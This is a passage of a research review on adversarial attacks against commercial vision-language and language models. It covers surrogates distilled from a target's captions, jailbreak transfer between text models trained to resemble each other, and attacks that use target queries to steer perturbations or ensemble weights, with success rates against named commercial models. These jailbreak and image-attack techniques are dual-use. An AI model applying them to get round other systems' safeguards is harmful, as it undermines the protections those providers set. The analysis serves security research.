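Lukyanov and colleagues needed few queries, but their targets were classifiers of 32 by 32 pixel images. The attack was untargeted, with a perturbation budget of about 13/255. With a very small student, it fooled a ten-class classifier after 33 queries on average. With a larger student it needed 530, because the larger student required more data to imitate the target.

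Further training improved the surrogate only slightly, raising the share of attempts that worked on the target from 66% after the first round to 72% after the nineteenth. The attack therefore achieved most of its success before the surrogate had learned much about the target's mistakes. The surrogate also learned only about images close to one photograph, so an attacker who wanted to alter a thousand photographs would have to repeat most of the work for each. This loses the main advantage of distillation, which is that a single set of answers can be used for every later attack.

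### Students of commercial text systems

According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), early work on copying models through their public interfaces focused mainly on image classifiers, and few studies attacked language models. Those few are useful here because their targets, like commercial VLMs, returned text.

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the translation systems of Google, Bing and Systran. They collected the systems' German translations of about 4.5 million English sentences and trained student models on them, without access to any probabilities. Each student came within 0.6 points of the system it copied on BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a human reference from 0 to 100.

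Inputs that caused errors in the students also caused errors in the commercial systems. When Wallace and colleagues changed "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help, Google's translation gave the temperature as 22°C, which is mild. Their study is the closest precedent for distilling a VLM from its captions, because the students learned only from the text the commercial systems returned.

Transferring an attack from the student to the target is probably harder with images than with translation, where the attacker replaces whole words and both models receive the same words. The altered pixels in an image attack form patterns that a person mostly overlooks, and their effect depends on how each encoder processes fine detail.

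Experiments by He and colleagues also show that two student models can answer equally well even though one is a much better surrogate than the other. The experiments used two sizes of BERT to classify news articles by topic.

| Target | Student | Student's accuracy | Transfer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
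| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |

The students' accuracy varied by about 1 point, but transfer was 10 to 17 points lower when the student's size didn't match the target's. The matching students also had the advantage of starting from the same public weights as the target. Someone attacking a commercial VLM doesn't know the model's size or its starting weights.

Training the surrogate on five times as many queries raised transfer by 6 to 12 points on three of the four datasets and lowered it by 1 point on the other. This suggests that closer imitation can improve a surrogate, but it does not show that a distilled surrogate is better than an ordinary one, because He and colleagues ran every attack, including the older ones used for comparison, on a student of the target.

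In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) trained a much smaller language model to copy how ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo answers questions about short passages. They trained it on 76,130 of ChatGPT's answers, which took two days and $50 to collect. The smaller model gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time.

Birch and colleagues' attack adds a false but relevant sentence to the passage. In one example, the passage says that the Woods Hole Research Center made a prediction about the Amazon forest, and the added sentence credits "Stark Industries" with a prediction about the "Bezos forest". Both ChatGPT and the student answered "Stark Industries". The original version of the attack succeeded against ChatGPT 26% of the time. When they generated more variations and sent ChatGPT those that had worked best on the student, the success rate rose by 11 percentage points.

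Choosing variations on the student clearly helped, but ChatGPT's answers may not have been the reason. Birch and colleagues also had a baseline model trained on the correct answers instead of ChatGPT's. The variations chosen on the student raised success against this baseline by 27 points, much more than against ChatGPT, so they may have exploited weaknesses that many question-answering models share. To measure the value of distillation, the researchers would have had to choose variations on the baseline as well and test those on ChatGPT. They instead compared the student's variations with the original attack, which involved no selection.

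### A copied radiology model

Shen and colleagues apply distillation to CheXagent, a VLM that writes reports on chest X-rays. CheXagent is an open model rather than a commercial one, but they treat it as if only its reports were available. Their attacker has no medical images and starts with 500 everyday pictures from a public collection.

Everyday pictures are poor queries for CheXagent, because it mostly described them in repetitive reports that rarely mentioned a disease. The method, ADA-STEAL, therefore makes the queries more varied. After the student has learned from the first reports, a separate language model writes examples of normal and abnormal findings. The attacker computes perturbations that make the student produce these findings, sends the altered pictures to CheXagent, and trains the student on the new reports. Three rounds took 1,500 queries in total.

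One student was IDEFICS, a general open VLM. Its reports were scored on how well their medical findings matched those in a radiologist's report. IDEFICS scored 0.7 before training, 12.5 after learning from unaltered pictures, and 15.6 with ADA-STEAL. CheXagent, the target, scored 20.7. A second student scored 18.7, but it was CheXagent with a general language model instead of the medically trained one. An attacker on a commercial VLM could not start from a model so close to the target.

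ADA-STEAL relies on transfer to some extent. CheXagent's report on an altered picture of a mushroom mentioned an enlarged heart and low lung volumes, and altered pictures generally produced more varied reports. But Shen and colleagues do not measure how often CheXagent reported the findings the attacker had chosen, so their experiment gives no attack success rate.

Their scores also do not directly measure how well the student imitates CheXagent, since they compare the student's reports with those of radiologists. A student could write reports as good as CheXagent's and make entirely different mistakes. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark of methods for copying language models, treats matching a target's outputs and solving the same tasks as separate goals. No method in the benchmark did best on both. An attacker needs a surrogate that makes the target's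 mistakes, although one with the same abilities would be enough for someone who wants a cheap replacement.

### The missing comparison

Searches of the research literature in December 2026 found no experiment that trained a surrogate on a commercial VLM's captions or answers and compared it with an open ensemble on the same target. The difficulty of collecting the answers is unlikely to be the only reason. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic of large distillation campaigns that used many accounts to copy its models' reasoning, coding and tool use. The people behind such campaigns want a capable model, so they have no need to test whether it is a good surrogate for adversarial images.

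Providers may in future make the data less useful to distillers. Diao and colleagues propose reusing the same random choices when different accounts send similar requests. Each user still gets normal answers, but a distiller with many accounts collects related answers instead of independent ones. In the simplest version, which has no prompts, 50 accounts yield no more information than one. Diao and colleagues tested the defence on image generation, mathematics and programming, but not on captions.

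To test whether distillation improves an open ensemble, researchers would need to add the same VLM before and after distillation and compare the success rates. Adding a small open VLM and a non-CLIP encoder had already raised success on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73% without any distillation, so the extra variety alone could explain a 13-point gain from a distilled VLM.

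## A test of distillation in language models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) used text-only language models to compare how well jailbreaks transferred from the same surrogates before and after distillation. To explain why a jailbreak found on one model often works on another, they hypothesized that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents its input. Models that represent text in similar ways should then share those flaws, and making a surrogate more like its target should improve transfer.

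### Measuring how alike two models are

Researchers cannot compare the internal vectors of two language models number by number, because the vectors may differ in length and in what each number stands for. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares neighbours instead, and treats two models as alike if they place the same items close together.

Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded one vector per instruction, about four fifths of the way through the network. For every instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest vectors. They measured the similarity of two models by dividing the number of neighbours in both models' lists by the number in at least one.

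Suppose each list contains two neighbours. For "How do I bake bread?", one model's list contains "How do I bake a cake?" and "How do I boil an egg?", while the other's contains "How do I bake a cake?" and "Write a poem about bread". The lists share one of three distinct neighbours. If both lists for a second instruction contain the same two neighbours, the models share three of five in total, so their similarity is 0.6.

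With lists of 100, a similarity of s means the models share 200s/(1 + s) neighbours per instruction on average. A score of 0.28 corresponds to about 44 shared neighbours and 0.42 to about 59. Two random lists would share about one.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) averages the shared fraction of each list, which would give 0.75 in the example instead of 0.6, and notes that the score reaches 1 once the lists are long enough to include every item. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) also criticises the measure for depending on the number of items. Neither problem affects a comparison of the same models before and after training if the items and the list length stay the same.

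### Twenty open models

Angell and colleagues first looked for a correlation in 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They sent each model 10,329 existing jailbreak prompts and collected ten answers to each. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and counted the prompt as successful if any score reached 0.5. One answer per prompt would have been unreliable, because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1.

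For each pair of models, they then measured how well a prompt's strength on one (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC measures only the ranking, so it can be high even when few prompts succeed. For example, if only 100 of the 10,329 prompts work on a well-defended target, and they are the 100 strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1.

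No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions of each pair, so the plot has only 190 distinct values for 380 ordered pairs. They found a tighter correlation among models with at least 14 billion parameters and concluded that the pattern becomes stronger with size. Only six of the models are that large, which leaves 15 pairs, and three of those consist of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

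Angell and colleagues also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the correlation look somewhat stronger than it would with a layer fixed in advance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), earlier work found that model size and the choice of layers can inflate similarity scores, but that the trend in neighbour-based measures remained after a correction.

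When Angell (2026) presented the work, a listener objected that a model before and after refusal training would represent harmless prompts almost identically, yet respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker test of similarity, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but it does not address the counterexample. All 20 models had safety training, so the study did not test pairs in which only one model had it.

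### Training on a teacher's harmless answers

To test for a causal link, not just a correlation, Angell and colleagues trained three student models to be more like teacher models from other families. Each teacher answered the 52,000 harmless instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset, and the student trained on the answers in a single pass. The researchers never sent the teachers harmful requests, because an attacker might want to avoid sending them to a commercial provider.

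Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless, and a student that never refuses would presumably be a poor stand-in for a target that does. The training data therefore also included 5,120 refusals that the student had written before fine-tuning. In the talk, Angell cited about 5,000 answers and 500 refusals, a tenth of the numbers in the paper. That difference would greatly affect the cost of such an attack.

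Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen-2.5 14B was trained on answers from Gemma-2 27B, and by between 0.10 and 0.12 in the other two pairs. These gains are substantial because Angell and colleagues had rarely seen a similarity above 0.5 between any two of the 20 models. Most of the increase came early in the epoch, so a fraction of the answers might have been enough to produce it.

The increase may be somewhat smaller on other text, because the similarity test used the first 10,000 Alpaca instructions and, according to the paper, the students had trained on the whole Alpaca dataset.

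### How much transfer improved

Angell and colleagues measured transfer in two ways. In the first, they kept the existing jailbreak prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold and averaged the teacher's highest scores on them. The teacher does not change while the student trains, so this average can rise only if a different set of prompts passes the threshold.

For example, suppose four prompts work on the student and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 on the teacher, an average of 0.5. If the last one stops working on the student after distillation, the average for the remaining three is 0.63. The student is now a better guide to which prompts to send, although no prompt has become more effective.

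One widely known jailbreak scored almost 0.9 on Qwen-2.5 7B before training. After Qwen had learned from Llama-3.1 8B, which resisted this jailbreak, Qwen resisted it much better too. A listener asked whether the resistance came from the teacher or from fine-tuning itself, and Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell. The 5,120 refusals in the training data are another possible cause.

The second measurement is closer to how an attacker would use a surrogate. The researchers computed new jailbreaks on each student, once before distillation and once after, and tried both sets on the teacher. The jailbreaks computed after distillation worked better on the teacher in all three pairs and at every threshold.

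Angell and colleagues show the transfer results only as plots. The table gives the approximate range of scores for existing prompts and the approximate top of the scale for new jailbreaks, across all thresholds.

| Student | Teacher | Rise in similarity | Existing prompts | New jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.10–0.12 | 0.90–1.00 | up to 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.10–0.12 | 0.55–0.75 | up to 0.24 |
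| Qwen-2.5 14B | Gemma-2 27B | 0.14 | 0.50–0.82 | up to 0.10 |

With existing prompts, the gain at any threshold was therefore at most about 0.1 for the smallest student, 0.2 for the middle one and 0.3 for the largest. The smallest student had little room for improvement because nearly every prompt that worked on it already worked on its teacher.

Angell described the gain with new jailbreaks as marginal for the smallest student and about 50% or more for the larger ones. Those are relative gains from a low base. If the largest student reached 0.10 after improving by half, it started at about 0.067, so distillation added about 0.03. The scores also count the best of ten answers, so an attacker with a single attempt would do worse.

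Angell suggested that student size probably explains why the larger pairs gained more. But the pairs also differ in their teachers, how far similarity rose and how much room they had to improve, and three pairs are too few to separate these factors.

### Whether the teacher's answers were the cause

Transfer improved after distillation, and Angell and colleagues conclude that the added similarity caused the improvement. The evidence for that cause is weaker, because transfer did not follow the same curve as similarity during training. They suggest that the curves differed because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

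The experiment also lacks a student trained on the same instructions with answers from an unrelated model. Training on 52,000 fluent answers may change a student in ways that depend little on which model wrote them. If jailbreaks computed on such a student transferred to the original teacher just as well, an attacker could train a student on a free public dataset without querying the target.

Other work makes it plausible that harmless answers convey more than their content. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered two teachers' behaviour to different degrees, distilled students on harmless data alone, and measured how much unsafe behaviour the students picked up. This study is related to Angell and colleagues' result but does not replicate it, because it examines what the student inherits, not whether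 attacks on the student work on the teacher.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* offers a competing explanation, linking the transfer of one type of jailbreak to three statistical properties related to refusal. If that is the main mechanism, the result has little bearing on false image descriptions, because getting a model to describe the wrong picture doesn't require overcoming a refusal.

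### Distillation within one family

In a control experiment, Angell and colleagues distilled models into smaller members of the same family, for example using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to train one with 3 billion. The paper says in one sentence, without figures, that similarity hardly changed, and it does not report whether transfer changed. This may still be the paper's most useful finding for an attacker choosing a surrogate, because it suggests that the benefit of distillation depends on how similar the surrogate already is to the target.

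The control also provides some evidence about the missing comparison. If training on any set of answers brought two models closer together, it should have done so for models in the same family too, unless they were already as close as they could get.

Angell and colleagues offer two explanations. The student's capacity may limit how closely it can match the teacher, and smaller models in a family have often already learned from a larger one or from the same data. A larger student could help an attacker if capacity is the limit, but if the models already share most of what the answers can convey, more answers would not help a student of any size. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model did move closer to Qwen, so it could at least learn from a teacher whose answers contained something new.

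### From text to images

All the teachers were open, text-only models, and Angell and colleagues list vision-language models among the cases that others still need to test. The main difficulty in applying the result to images is that similarity may mean something different for them.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal vectors. Suppose one model stores how dog-like a picture is in the first number of a vector and how cat-like it is in the second, while another model uses the reverse order. Both models give the same answer to every picture, so any altered picture that fools one also fools the other. But adding 1 to the first number shifts one model's answer toward dog and the other's toward cat.

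Gupta and colleagues work this out for vectors of any length. If the second model's vectors are a random rotation of the first's, and H is the number of values in each vector, the effect of an internal attack on the second model is on average about

√(2 / (πH))

of its effect on the first, and it is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one. For vectors of 4,096 values, that is about 1.2%.

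The neighbour measure cannot detect this problem, because swapping or rotating the numbers leaves the distances between pictures unchanged. Both models therefore produce the same lists of neighbours and have a similarity of 1. Distillation could raise the similarity that Angell and colleagues measured without making internal attacks transfer better.

Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on internal vectors do transfer between models whose vectors line up directly. They fine-tuned one Llama model on three datasets and saved 13 versions. The versions' vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and the attacks transferred consistently between them. Between independently developed models, the similarity was below 0.05 and the attacks almost never transferred.

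They argue that an image acts like an internal attack on a VLM's language model. The published version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, explains that text reaches the language model through a shared set of discrete tokens, while each VLM has its own projector for images. Just after the projector, no two of the VLMs they compared had similar vectors. When they skipped the encoder and projector and altered the language model's image input directly, jailbreaks did transfer. This would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues had so little success with image jailbreaks. It is also a problem for distillation, because a student can learn to give the target's answers with a projector whose vectors are very different from the target's.

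The argument applies less well to attacks that make a model describe an image falsely. An attacker changes pixels, and the student and the target receive the same pixels. In Gupta and colleagues' own tests on image classifiers, attacks on the pixels transferred between networks, while attacks on internal layers mostly did not. Attacks built on public CLIP encoders also mislead most commercial VLMs about what a picture shows, even though those VLMs presumably have their own projectors. For this kind of attack, the student's projector may matter less than whether its encoder responds to altered pixels as the target's does. Angell and colleagues' experiment has no counterpart to that encoder.

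The types of jailbreak that transferred may be a better guide to images. In the 2026 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues report that prompts in ordinary language, such as those that assign the model a persona, transferred far more often than prompts in a cipher. They think the ordinary-language prompts exploit representations that models share, while the ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. A perturbation that contains a faint but recognisable cat resembles an ordinary-language prompt, and one that depends on the fine detail of a particular encoder resembles a cipher. If the comparison holds, distillation would mainly help with such fine detail.

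Angell and colleagues also used a different baseline, comparing each distilled student with the same student before training rather than with an open ensemble. If a single open VLM misled a target on 20% of images and distillation raised that rate by half, the new rate would be 30%, far below O-Attack's average of 77%.

The within-family result suggests that distilling a VLM should help most when the available surrogates are least like it. This is an inference from text models, and nobody appears to have tested it on images. Attacks built on public encoders already fool some targets easily, such as Grok 4.3. Such a target would be like a teacher from the student's own family, so distillation should help less. Seed 2.0 Lite and the GPT-6 models are more promising targets, if they resist those attacks because their encoders are unusual.

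Even with such a target, a moderate increase in similarity may not be enough. After the largest gain in the text experiment, the student and teacher still disagreed on about 41 of every 100 neighbours. In the tests with different encoders on LLaVA, similarity helped little unless the surrogate matched the target's encoder very closely. An attacker would also have trouble measuring the training's progress, because the neighbour measure requires the internal vectors of both models, and a commercial provider does not release its model's vectors.

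## Using target queries to guide an open ensemble

An attacker can also use the target's answers without training a model on them. Public encoders still supply the gradients, and the answers only guide the attack, for example towards the part of the image where a change matters most. Because the same attack can run with and without the answers, this approach measures the value of information about a target more directly than any distillation experiment so far.

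### Finding the parts of a picture that matter

The tests on LLaVA suggested that a VLM may rely on different parts of a picture from those that matter most to its own encoder. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy start from the same problem. Their attack, VISTA, asks a VLM 121 questions while hiding different patches of the picture behind gray blocks. VISTA-Proxy asks Qwen3-VL, and VISTA-Victim asks the target.

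Of the three questions about each partly hidden picture, one asks for a neutral description, one tests whether the model thinks the content the attacker wants is present, and one encourages the model to see that content. VISTA turns the answers into a score for the patch:

w₁D + w₂C + w₃I + w₄S

D measures how much the neutral description changes when the patch is hidden. C and I measure how strongly the answers to the second and third questions point to the intended content. S measures how far the neutral description moves from the original content towards the intended content. The weights add up to 1, and D has the largest weight.

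Suppose the picture shows a butterfly on a flower. If covering a wing with the gray block changes the description from "a butterfly on a pink flower" to "a pink flower", the wing patch gets a high D. A patch of blurred background gets a low D because covering it doesn't change the description.

The scores form a map of the picture. Where the map is high, VISTA allows the full perturbation budget and gives the gradients more weight. Elsewhere it allows a smaller budget. It also gives more weight to surrogates whose attention resembles the map. The ensemble has eight public encoders: five CLIP models, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the InternVL encoder.

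### The target's answers compared with an open model's

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested both versions on 100 image pairs with a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3.

| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | VISTA-Proxy | VISTA-Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 20% | 64% | 70% |

On GPT-5 and Gemini, neither version clearly outperformed attacks that don't use the target's answers. On Claude, both did much better than those attacks, although other groups have measured much higher rates for M-Attack on the same model.

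The target's own answers added 4 points on GPT-5, 4 on Gemini and 6 on Claude. With 100 pairs, gaps of this size could easily be chance. If the two versions' results are independent samples with success rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 100 ].

For Claude, p₁ is 0.64 and p₂ is 0.70, so the margin of error is 13 points. The three gaps are 4 ± 6, 4 ± 10 and 6 ± 13 points, and each range includes zero. Their average is 4.7 points with a margin of about 5.9, so its range includes zero too.

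A paired analysis could be more precise. If both versions used the same 100 pairs, as seems likely, only the pairs on which one version succeeded and the other failed affect the gap. The 6-point gap on Claude might come from six pairs on which only VISTA-Victim succeeded and none on which only VISTA-Proxy did. The margin of error would then be about 5 points, just small enough to make the gap clear. If VISTA-Victim alone succeeded on 18 pairs and VISTA-Proxy alone on 12, the margin would be 11 points. The paper reports only the totals, so either is possible.

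Other choices affected the result on Claude about as much as the source of the answers did. Using the older Qwen2.5-VL as the proxy lowered the success rate from 64% to 62%. Weighting the four parts of the score equally raised VISTA-Proxy to 68%, only 2 points below VISTA-Victim, while giving even more weight to D lowered it to 53%. Equal weights did worse on GPT-5 and Gemini, and an attacker would need some feedback from Claude to know that equal weights work better on it.

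The number of patches also mattered. When VISTA-Victim built its map from the target's answers by hiding only 20 patches, using 61 queries, it succeeded on 90% of images against GPT-5, 79% against Gemini and 59% against Claude. All three rates are below those of VISTA-Proxy, which hid 40 patches, built its map from an open model's answers and sent the targets no queries. Raising VISTA-Victim's queries from 121 to 361 changed its rates by at most 2 points. This makes sense because a 224 by 224 pixel picture has only 49 patches of the size VISTA hides, so 40 of them cover most of it.

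With guidance from Qwen3-VL's answers, VISTA-Proxy beat FOA-Attack on open targets by 11 and 15 points on two Qwen2.5-VL models, 16 on InternVL3, 9 on LLaVA and 7 on GLM-4.1V. The improvement was no larger on the Qwen models than on InternVL3, even though the guidance came from a Qwen model, so models from different developers seem to rely on broadly similar parts of a picture.

### What the guidance itself added

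Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also ran the attack without any answers. VISTA-Victim's success rate fell from 97% to 91% on GPT-5 and from 85% to 83% on Gemini, but from 70% to 19% on Claude. The 51-point drop on Claude has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance cannot explain it. The two versions of the attack are identical without answers, so using an open model's answers adds 45 points to the success rate on Claude, and using Claude's own answers instead adds another 6.

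It is less clear why the guidance helped so much. The map may show which parts of the picture matter to Claude, or any uneven map may help by concentrating the perturbation. One of the paper's tests partly supports the second explanation. When VISTA-Proxy used only S, the weakest of the four signals, it succeeded on 63% of images against GPT-5, down from 91% without guidance. Yet against Claude, the same map raised the success rate from 19% to 54%, which was most of the benefit of guidance.

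A random map would distinguish between the two explanations. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on four open VLMs in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*. Their attack, which uses no surrogate, ranks 49 patches by how much the target's answer changes when each one is hidden, replaces up to four patches with noise, and refines the noise through further queries. In the control, the attack chose the patches at random.

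The attacker wanted the models to answer "Unknown", and the attack was scored by how similar their captions were to that word. On BLIP-2, the similarity was 0.436 for unaltered pictures, 0.697 with noise in random patches and 0.833 with noise in the highest-ranked patches. Across the four models, noise in random patches produced 56% to 66% of the rise produced by noise in the highest-ranked ones. The position of the noise clearly mattered, but more than half of the effect did not depend on the ranking. These proportions may not hold for VISTA, because visible noise in a few patches may behave differently from a faint change spread over a picture.

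VISTA gives the most weight to encoders with patches close to 32 pixels, the kind that had worked best against Claude 3.7. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed this weighting, the success rate fell by 13 or 14 points on all three targets, so the weighting helped about as much against the other two as against Claude.

Guidance also reduced the detail that the attack conveyed. Gemini's captions contained at least two of the intended image's three keywords for 29% of VISTA-Victim's images, compared with 55% without guidance, which was about the same as for M-Attack. On GPT-5, M-Attack reached 63% and VISTA-Victim 39%. On these models, VISTA shifts the description to the intended subject about as often as the older attacks do, but it conveys fewer details, perhaps because it restricts changes in much of the picture.

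At a strict threshold of 0.8, VISTA-Victim's success rate on Claude fell to 7%. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 25% on Claude 4.6 at the same threshold without target queries. Its test may differ in other ways, so we can't tell from these figures which attack is stronger.

VISTA gives mixed evidence on whether knowledge of the target matters more when the perturbation is smaller. At 8/255, VISTA-Victim succeeded on 82% of images against GPT-5, compared with 66% for FOA-Attack, a much larger lead than at 16/255. On Gemini it was about level with M-Attack, at 46% and 45%. On Claude it had no advantage over FOA-Attack, and both succeeded on only 5%. Knowing where to change the picture did not help when the budget was too small for the public encoders' pattern to have much effect on Claude. A surrogate with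 an encoder more similar to Claude's might help there, because it would improve the pattern.

### Asking the target to compare two images

VISTA queries the target before the attack begins. An attacker can instead start with a finished image from an open ensemble and use the target's responses to improve it. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeatedly made a small random change to an image, showed the target both versions, and asked which was closer to the attacker's goal. They kept the change if the target chose the new version.

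Asking a model to compare images works better than asking it for a confidence score. When asked how confident it was that a picture contained a dog, an open Qwen model nearly always gave one of a few values, such as 5 or 95, even as the picture changed. Its comparisons followed its internal scores much more closely than these values did. The smallest Qwen model tested could not make the comparison and always chose the first image, regardless of their order.

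The starting images came from three CLIP models. The attack could use up to 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 32/255, twice the usual size. It was untargeted, and it succeeded if the target model responded that the original object was not in the picture.

| Target | Queries alone | CLIP ensemble alone | Ensemble, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
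| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

The test used only 57 images, so the gain was five images on GPT-5 mini and 19 on Opus 4. In a targeted version, the queries raised the success rate on GPT-5 mini from 70.1% to 79.0%.

The queries helped most on Opus 4, where the ensemble alone worked worst, and added little on GPT-4o mini, where it already worked. In VISTA, too, information from answers helped most on the target that resisted attacks built on public encoders. Zhang, Ding and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models use an encoder very similar to the public CLIP models and that Claude's encoder is less similar.

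Most of the gains from combining the two attacks are no larger than an attacker could get by running them separately. If the attacks succeeded independently of each other, at least one would work on about 82% of images for GPT-5 mini, 65% for Haiku 3.5, 56% for Sonnet 3.7 and 50% for Opus 4. The combined attack reached 81%, 60%, 56% and 65%, so it clearly beat this estimate only on Opus 4. The two attacks probably tend to fail on the same images, though, so the true rates for running them separately would be somewhat lower.

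The experiment does not show how much of the gain depended on the target's own answers. The attacker could have run the same comparisons on a large open VLM, as VISTA-Proxy does with its questions, and sent only the final image to the target. If that worked nearly as well, the 1,000 queries would have provided mainly general information about images rather than information specific to the target.

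The older way of using queries, in which the attacker estimates gradients from the model's answers to many random changes to the image, did much worse. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested Zhao and colleagues' 2023 method with the same number of queries as VISTA-Victim. With 61, 121 or 241 queries, Zhao and colleagues' method succeeded on at most 2% of images against each of the three commercial models. However, it started from one CLIP encoder, so its low rates reflect a weak starting image as well as an inefficient use of queries.

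### Tuning the mix of surrogates

Ensemble attacks usually give each surrogate the same weight, but tests of M-Attack showed that the most useful encoder depends on the target. The target's answers could help an attacker find better weights.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, used target queries to adjust the weights of a surrogate ensemble when attacking image classifiers. They computed an adversarial image on 20 equally weighted surrogates and sent it to the target. If it failed, they computed two new images, one with a single surrogate's weight raised slightly and one with it lowered, and sent both to the target. They kept the weights that brought the target's scores closer to the wrong label they wanted, then moved on to the next surrogate.

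This is efficient because the search adjusts only 20 numbers, one for each surrogate, instead of about 150,000 color values. On the classifier VGG-19, the targeted attack succeeded on 54% of images at the first query and on 96% within 50 queries, with an average of three queries per image. Two earlier methods that also combined surrogates with queries needed around 90 to 100 queries to succeed on about 89% of images.

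Each query provided both an answer from the target and another attempt, so either could have contributed to the rise from 54% to 96%. Another experiment by Cai and colleagues helps separate the two effects. They tuned the weights on VGG-19, saved every adversarial image produced along the way, and sent these one after another to each of six other classifiers until one worked. The six classifiers' answers only determined when to stop and did not affect the adversarial images. Even so, the attack eventually succeeded on nearly all images for five of the six.

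Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying several different mixes, regardless of which model the attacker used to choose them. The exception was ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, where success rose from 18% to 63% and then levelled off. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a vision transformer. Using the target's own scores to set the weights might have helped more there, but changing the weights cannot add a pattern that is missing from all the surrogates.

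The method also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a ranked list of labels for an image. With a perturbation budget of 12/255, it changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, using 2.9 queries on average. This attack was untargeted. A VLM returns a caption, so an attacker aiming for a specific caption would first need a judge to score how close the output is to it, and a small change in the ensemble weights might not alter the output at all.

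*DART* (ICML 2026) applies a related idea to commercial VLMs. It trains a graph neural network on how well adversarial images transfer from one VLM to another, then uses the network to select the surrogates that should transfer best to a given target. To learn about a new commercial model, it would presumably need a record of which images had misled that model, which only earlier queries could supply.

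DART also changes the objective. It treats randomly altered copies of a picture as samples from a distribution, and brings the distributions of the adversarial and intended pictures closer together instead of matching two single vectors. If DART outperforms other attacks, either change could be the reason. To measure what the choice of surrogates adds, researchers would have to compare the selected ensemble with a random one of equal size, using the same objective for both.

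### Learning how the target prepares an image

An attacker has to recompute most of the maps, comparisons and weights described above for each picture. Hu and colleagues asked VLMs grid questions that reveal the target's patch size and how it resizes images, which an attacker can reuse for every picture. Using this information raised their attack's success rate by 8 points on GPT-4o and 5 points on Claude 3.7.

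Hu and colleagues drew on a set of 1,000 images. If they used all of them, the margin of error on each gain is about 3 points. But all six rates for their own attacks end in .5, which would be a strange coincidence with 1,000 images and is easier to explain with 200. With 200 images, the margins would be about 7 points, so the gain on GPT-4o would barely exceed its margin and the gain on Claude would be uncertain.

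The attack was also designed to fail on the other company's model. The version for GPT-4o lowered success on Claude from 13.5% to 4.5%, and the version for Claude lowered success on GPT-4o from 78.5% to 62.5%. This shows that resizing strongly affects which model a perturbation misleads. An attack that only imitated the target's resizing might gain more than 8 and 5 points, because it would not have to compromise between two aims.

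Each sweep through about 40 sizes of square took 48,000 queries, though Hu and colleagues say about 8,000 are enough to show the pattern. One sweep revealed the patch size of Claude 3.7. GPT-4o required four more sweeps on black canvases of different sizes, and then the test that identified the size of its resized images. An attacker can reuse the results for any number of images. The results may also stay valid longer than a trained surrogate. Claude 4.5 showed the same 14-pixel pattern as Claude 3.7, so an attacker could have reused the patch size measured on the older model.

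## What the cases show about cost and success

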